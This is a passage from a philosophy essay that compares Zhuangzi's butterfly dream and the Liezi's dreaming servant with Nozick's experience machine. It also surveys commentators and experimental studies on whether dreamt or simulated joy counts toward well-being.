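Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Death, Self, and Oneness in the Incomprehensible Zhuangzi*, uses Ziporyn's translation and takes the doubt at face value, so that Zhuangzi thinks it at least possible that he is a butterfly dreaming he is human. Schwitzgebel doesn't try to fit this into a system, because he thinks Zhuangzi held conflicting views and shared them openly. In his account, waking up as something else after death is one of several possibilities that Zhuangzi took seriously and that could comfort people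 afraid to die.

The French philosopher René Descartes raised a similar doubt in the seventeenth century. Inglis (2023), in *Dreaming Philosophers*, contrasts Descartes, who looked for certainty and found it in his own existence as a thinking thing, with Zhuangzi, who concluded that identities are fluid. Descartes's answer would not have settled Zhuangzi's question, because a man and a dreaming butterfly could both be sure they were thinking and still not know which of the two they were.

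Allinson objects that asking whether we are dreaming makes sense only if dreaming and waking differ, and that a consistent sceptic would keep quiet. The first point is right, but the sceptic can accept it. Zhuang Zhou affirms that there is a distinction and is unsure only which side of it he is on. On the second point, Schwitzgebel notes that Zhuangzi often asks questions where other philosophers would make assertions. When asked whether he knows that he doesn't know, one of his characters replies, "How could I know that?"

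*A Reconstruction of Arguments* reports a more practical reason for trusting waking life, from the commentator Jiang Yu. When we are awake we can recall and understand a dream, but in a dream we cannot do the same for waking life. Jiang added that waking experience usually has a clear plot, while dreams are fragmentary. The butterfly fits his first point, since it knows nothing of Zhuang Zhou. Hertogh suggests that the puzzle arises because Zhuang Zhou remembers the dream, and that only the man, who has both experiences to compare, is in doubt. But in the speech about the great awakening, people sometimes interpret one dream inside another, which counts against Jiang because it means they can recall and explain a dream while still asleep.

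### Guo Xiang and the later commentators

Guo Xiang, who died in 312 and wrote the most influential commentary on the *Zhuangzi*, thought that dreaming and waking really are distinct, as life and death are. In his view, the butterfly could flutter about joyfully because its role was "in each moment fixed". Haverford College's *Zhuangzi's Butterfly Dream* (2016) takes this to mean that each phase is complete in itself, so there is no reason to value either one less. Zhuang Zhou's mistake is to look for one self that runs through both.

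If each phase is complete, nobody can dismiss the servant's joy at night as a mere dream. But this completeness also undermines his reckoning that his nights make up for his days, which requires the same person to live through both. If the ruler and the bondman are separate selves, one is happy and the other wretched, and the ruler's banquets don't console the bondman.

*A Reconstruction of Arguments* describes four positions taken by later commentators on the *Zhuangzi*: waking is more real, dreaming is more real, the two are equal, or a wise person forgets the distinction. Jiang Yu defended the first, but also argued that dreams are more efficacious (靈) because they show what lies outside rational thought. Chu Boxiu, a Daoist scholar of the Southern Song dynasty (1127–1279), treated the two as equal because a person in either state does not know about the other, and inferred that the living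 should not worry about death. The Chongxuan school, which drew on Buddhist ideas, held the fourth position. Its members thought that people who insist that dreaming and waking are equal are still attached to an opinion, and should let go of that too.

Cheng Xuanying, who belonged to this school, came closest to describing the servant's case. He observed that some people have bad experiences in daily life but good dreams, so it is possible that we live in sorrow and become joyful after death. Cheng mentions only people like the servant, while Zhuangzi's own examples include counterparts to both men in the *Liezi*. The servant resembles the person who dreams of wine and weeps in the morning, and Mr Yin resembles the one who weeps in a dream and goes hunting.

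Cheng also draws a different conclusion from the servant's. He uses good dreams as an analogy for death, to persuade people not to fixate on the change from one state to another, and does not weigh days against nights as the servant does. Mr Yin would find the analogy less comforting, since his experience suggests that something worse follows a comfortable life. *A Reconstruction of Arguments* places Cheng's remark under the view that dreaming is more real, but concedes that it shows only that dreams may be preferable for some people. This weaker claim is enough for the servant, since he can prefer his nights without thinking them more real than his days.

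### Zhuang Zhou and the servant

The two stories resemble each other less than their shared subject suggests.

| | Zhuang Zhou | The old servant |
|---|---|---|
| How often he has the dream | once | every night |
| How he feels in the dream | happy | joyful beyond compare |
| Whether he knows in the dream who he is by day | no | the story leaves this open |
| Whether he remembers the dream when awake | yes | yes |
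| Whether he doubts which state is real | yes | no |
| What he asks | which of the two he is | whether he has reason to complain |

The butterfly's happiness is also less certain than the servant's. Watson's "happy with himself" fits a note in which Zhong reads 喻 as 愉, "pleased". In Graham's translations, the butterfly suits its own fancy or is just what it wanted to be, which is close to happiness but does not name it. Either way, the happiness is incidental, because Zhuang Zhou could have been just as puzzled after dreaming that he was a miserable butterfly. The servant's argument, however, depends on the joy in his dreams.

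Oddly, Zhuang Zhou doubts after a single dream, while the old servant, who returns to his throne every night, never wonders whether the throne is his real life, though he has much more reason to. He tells his sympathiser that he becomes a prince at night, without adding that he only dreams it. He knows he is a servant when he wakes, and he counts both lives as his own.

A hedonist can judge how good the servant's life is without answering Zhuang Zhou's question about which life is the dream. Suppose the old man is really a ruler who keeps dreaming that he toils for Mr Yin. If his hours of joy and misery stay the same, then on a mental-state view his life is exactly as good as if he were really a servant who dreams of ruling. Only people who care whether he really governs a state, as well as how governing feels, need to know which of his two lives is the dream.

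## What the experience machine adds

Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument against judging a life only by how it feels from the inside. Writers have compared the machine with Zhuangzi's butterfly, but apparently no published work compares it with the servant, so this comparison is not part of the traditional reading of the *Liezi*.

### Nozick's argument

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, when you are actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached. You pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. While you are in the tank, you think it is really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out to look after them.

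Nozick expects people to refuse, and suggests three reasons. We want to do things, not just feel as if we are doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has long been in the tank is "an indeterminate blob", and there is no answer to whether he is brave or kind. Finally, the machine confines us to a world that people have made, without contact with any deeper reality. Nozick then imagines a machine that would give us whatever character we liked, and another that would produce any result in the world that we could have produced ourselves. These disturb him too, because they would live our lives for us.

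Nozick returned to the machine in 1989, in *The Examined Life*, and this time asked whether to plug in for the rest of one's life. He asked whether this would be the very best life, not just whether it would be better than a life of torture. It should be the best if all that matters about a life is how it feels. He also described someone who takes pride in his art and his family, although the critics only pretend to admire his work, his partner has secret affairs and his children detest him. Nozick says that this person is living in "a dream world", and that few of us would want such a life for our children.

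As an argument against hedonism, this comes to:

1. If hedonism is true, the life with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain is the best life for the person who lives it.
2. The machine can give a person a greater balance of pleasure over pain than real life can.
3. So if hedonism is true, a person does best to plug in for life.
4. But a life in the machine is not the best life for a person.
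5. So hedonism is false.

A similar argument works against any other mental-state view, since the machine can supply whatever feelings the view counts as good. The controversial step is the fourth, which rests on people's reluctance to plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Experience Machine* points out that this reluctance proves nothing by itself, since most people also value wealth and it doesn't follow that everyone should. The article favors a more modest version, on which the best explanation of why so many people care about reality is that reality is valuable. A hedonist can answer this version by finding a better explanation.

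Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the machine's pleasures are worthless. Nozick calls happiness precious and allows that the machine's pleasures might be acceptable "in limited doses". He could therefore agree that the dreams are good for the servant, while denying that an hour of dreamt joy is worth as much as an equally joyful hour awake. If dreamt joy counts for half as much, the servant's dreams must be twice as joyful to make up for the same hardship by day.

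### Nozick's reasons applied to the servant

The servant dreams that he governs a state, but he settles none of its affairs. The University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* gives a more ordinary example, of someone who dreams of solving a puzzle and wakes to find they have solved nothing. But Nozick applies this reason only to experiences we want because we want to do the thing itself. Ruling well is one of these, while watching a spectacle mostly means seeing and hearing it. A banquet is somewhere in between, because the food may taste just as good in a dream, but no real guests are there. Nozick's point therefore counts more against the servant's joy in governing than against his other pleasures, and the story does not say how much of his joy comes from each.

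It is also an advantage in one respect that the servant has no real subjects, because he can spend every night on excursions and banquets without neglecting anyone. King Mu was so delighted by his journey of the spirit that he stopped caring about affairs of state and set off on his travels, which was presumably bad for the people he ruled.

Nozick's worry about character hardly applies to the old servant. He is awake for most of his life, does exhausting work and answers a sympathiser without self-pity, so we can say plenty about what sort of person he is. There may be no answer to whether he is a just king in his dreams, but nobody thinks people lose their characters when they fall asleep.

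It is harder to say whether he is cut off from a deeper reality. Nobody designed his dream, but if his mind made it from what he knows about lords and palaces, it goes no deeper than the machine. Nozick notes that people disagree in the same way about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way to reach a deeper reality. The *Liezi* chapter holds that the spirit meets something in dreams, so a Daoist reader could regard the servant's dreams as a way to reach a deeper reality. Either way, he is alone in his dream. Nozick finds it distressing that each person in the machine has a private illusion, and thinks a shared one might be less objectionable, though still objectionable.

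### Where the cases differ

The servant didn't choose his dreams, so he can't be accused of running away from life. That mainly affects how we judge the decision to plug in, since an unchosen pleasure feels no worse. But for Nozick, choosing freely is itself part of what we want to be real. Someone who plugs in makes at least one real choice about their happiness, which the servant never does.

The servant also wakes up every morning. In the 1974 version people leave the tank every two years, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 9% of those who refused in one experiment said, in effect, that getting out would be depressing. A hedonist should count any such disappointment against the dreams. But waking also improves the servant's life by Nozick's standards. The artist with the unfaithful partner will never find out the truth, so his opinion of his whole life is wrong. The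 servant is mistaken only while he dreams, and he knows he is a bondman when he adds up his days and nights.

Plugging in for life would mean losing one's friends, one's work and everything else one might have done. The servant has to sleep anyway, so he gives up only dreamless sleep. This difference matters only to the decision whether to have the experiences, because a pleasure is no better for requiring less sacrifice. But it explains why someone who would never plug in might see nothing wrong with the servant's dreams. They resemble Nozick's limited doses, although they add up to a large amount over a lifetime of nights.

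The old man's waking life is also wretched, which is the sort of case Nozick set aside in 1989. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, imagines somebody who is alone, in constant pain and unable to escape except by plugging in. Such a person could reasonably choose the machine because the pleasure it offers outweighs contact with reality, while still thinking that such contact is good in itself. Rowland calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism. So even if the old man would happily dream for ever, he need not be a hedonist, since he may just have very little to lose in waking life.

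### Why people refuse the machine

Everyone who considers Nozick's offer is, as far as they know, outside the machine. Their refusal may therefore come from status quo bias, the tendency to prefer a situation because one is already in it. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the offer. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up that has left your brain plugged into an experience machine all your life, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

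De Brigard gave different groups of students different descriptions of the life outside. In the group told that they would wake in a maximum security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 50% of those told that they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The prison result is weak evidence of status quo bias, because avoiding prison is a good reason to stay. The Monaco result is better evidence, since half the students turned down a life that was both real and very pleasant. But the groups had only about 24 students each, and another philosopher, Basil Smith, objected that people who leave the machine lose the friends and places they know, and wanting to keep those is not a bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still thinks the reversed case supports an explanation by cognitive biases, and mentions risk aversion as well as status quo bias.

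Dan Weijers tried to write a version without these distortions. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he first gave Nozick's own version to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, for example that the machine might not work properly. Weijers then removed some of the distractions, asked students to choose for a stranger, and made the stranger equally used to both lives. In this last version, 55% of 77 students chose the machine. His *There's No Place Like Home* (2019) attributes about 16 percentage points of the rise from 16% to 55% to removing distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo. Status quo bias thus seems to explain some of the refusals, but less than a third of the change.

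Boris is much like the servant. He has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine and nearly all his worst outside it. Unlike the servant, he didn't notice the switches until somebody told him, and he now has to choose one kind of life for good. The students who chose the machine for him were in effect advising the old servant never to wake up. They were not asked whether the happy half of Boris's life had made up for the unhappy half.

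Rowland objects that Boris would be much happier in the machine, so people could choose it for him and still value reality. To remove that difference, Rowland told 81 people recruited online that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the study badly flawed because it had no option for saying that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A more serious problem is that Boris would lose no happiness by living the real life, so even somebody nearly certain of hedonism should choose it in case hedonism is wrong. Rowland's result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much happiness they would give up for it.

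Relationships account for part of that weight. In 2019 Weijers asked 140 American adults whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine, and 42% said yes. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, and 68% said yes, even though they would meet only simulations of them. The means of delivery matters too. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% would accept a machine, while 53% would accept a pill that gave pleasant experiences. But people who take the pill stay in the real world, with feelings that may not suit their circumstances, so the pill tests something different from the machine.

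Professional philosophers are more reluctant. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 13% said they would enter the machine and about 77% said they would not. Their training may not make these answers more reliable. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr 2018) found evidence that philosophers are not immune to other people's biases. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others ignored some of the story's conditions or imagined things not in it.

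The experiments by De Brigard, Weijers and Rowland all made people choose between the machine and reality, but the servant has both reality and the dream. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, come closer to his question by studying how people apply words such as "happy" and "good life". They found that these judgements depend far more on someone's state of mind than on their outward circumstances. So most people would probably call the servant happy at night, whatever they would choose for themselves.

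### A drug that ends the dreams

Suppose a doctor offers the old man a drug that would end his dreams and change nothing else. He would sleep as soundly, work as hard and feel the same by day, but he would no longer dream that he is a king. Would he take it?

Judging by what he tells his sympathiser, the servant would refuse the doctor's offer. That would show that he prefers the dreams to dreamless sleep, but not that joy in a dream counts for as much as joy awake. The doctor isn't offering him any waking joy, so even Nozick could advise him to refuse. The servant might also refuse out of status quo bias, since he has dreamed of ruling his state every night for years. We can test this with a second old man whose days are equally bitter but who has no dreams, and who is offered a drug that would start them. If he accepts and the servant refuses, both prefer the dreams, and status quo bias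 can't be the reason. If both refuse, they may be keeping what they are used to.

It would be much worse for hedonism if the first man took the drug. He would be giving up the only pleasant part of his life just to stop believing something false every night. He couldn't be trying to avoid the disappointment of waking up, because the drug leaves his mornings as they are. A hedonist would have to say that he was making a mistake, perhaps out of pride. Anyone who thought he had chosen wisely would have to reject the mental-state view.

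Mr Yin would take the drug immediately, and it would be odd to tell him that he had nothing to gain because nobody was really beating him. Anyone who agrees that the drug would do him good accepts that at least some dreamt experiences matter. They could still hold that pain is bad wherever it occurs but joy is good only when it is about something real. But then the drug would take nothing of value from the servant, and the doctor could slip it into his food without harming him, which seems hard to believe.

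To measure how much dreamt joy counts for the old man, we could offer him a real banquet in exchange for dreamt ones that last as long and are exactly as enjoyable. If he would give up at most one dreamt banquet for it, he values the two equally, and if he would give up at most two, he values dreamt joy half as much as real joy. The offer is a banquet rather than a reign because a real king affects real people, and the old man might want the throne for their sake.

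### Huazi and the man of Yan

The servant's dream combines two things that could make his joy worth less. He doesn't know his real situation while dreaming, and he is happy about things that do not exist. The stories of Huazi, who was cured of his forgetfulness, and of the man of Yan separate the two.

Huazi, whom Graham spells Hua-tzu, forgets by evening what he received in the morning. He forgets to walk when in the street and to sit down when at home. After a diviner, a shaman and a doctor fail to help, his wife and children offer half their property to a Confucian who says he can cure him. The Confucian takes away Huazi's clothes, then his food, then the light, and is delighted when Huazi looks for each. Once cured, Huazi dismisses his wife, punishes his sons and chases the Confucian with a spear. He says that when he forgot things he was "boundless" and did not notice whether heaven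 and earth existed.

Huazi has lived both ways and wants to go back, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he gives it just as he remembers decades of trouble, which makes a fair comparison difficult. He claims only that he was free of joys and sorrows alike, not that he was happy. The Confucian's tests suggest that he could still feel cold and hunger, so he had mainly lost the pleasure and pain of looking back and looking ahead. If his memories and fears were mostly painful, a hedonist could agree that the cure harmed him. Nozick's worry about character applies much better to him than to the servant, since a man who forgets to sit down has little character of any particular kind. But Huazi was not deceived, because he had few beliefs about his life rather than false ones. Anyone who thinks his forgetfulness was bad for him must therefore value awareness itself, as well as the absence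 of error.

The man of Yan weeps at a mound that his companions falsely call his father's tomb. His feelings grow as the joke goes on, from a solemn look at the false city to a sigh at the shrine, tears at the cottage and sobs at the tomb. The real places move him less, so a feeling can be stronger when its object is false. Likewise, the servant's joy could be beyond compare even though he has no subjects. If only feelings count, the joke caused the man some grief and then spared him some, so it may have done little harm overall. Nozick wants important emotions to fit the facts, and could say that the man lost something at his father's real tomb that he will not get back. The servant might suffer a similar loss if he ever became free and rich, and found real banquets dull after years of dreaming about better ones.

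The companions of the man of Yan also made a fool of him, as the critics and the family do to Nozick's artist. Some of what seems bad in both cases is how other people treat the deceived person, and it is hard to tell how much. The servant's dream avoids this complication because nobody is laughing at him or pretending to obey him. Anyone who still thinks his joy is worth less than a real king's must object to the falsehood itself.
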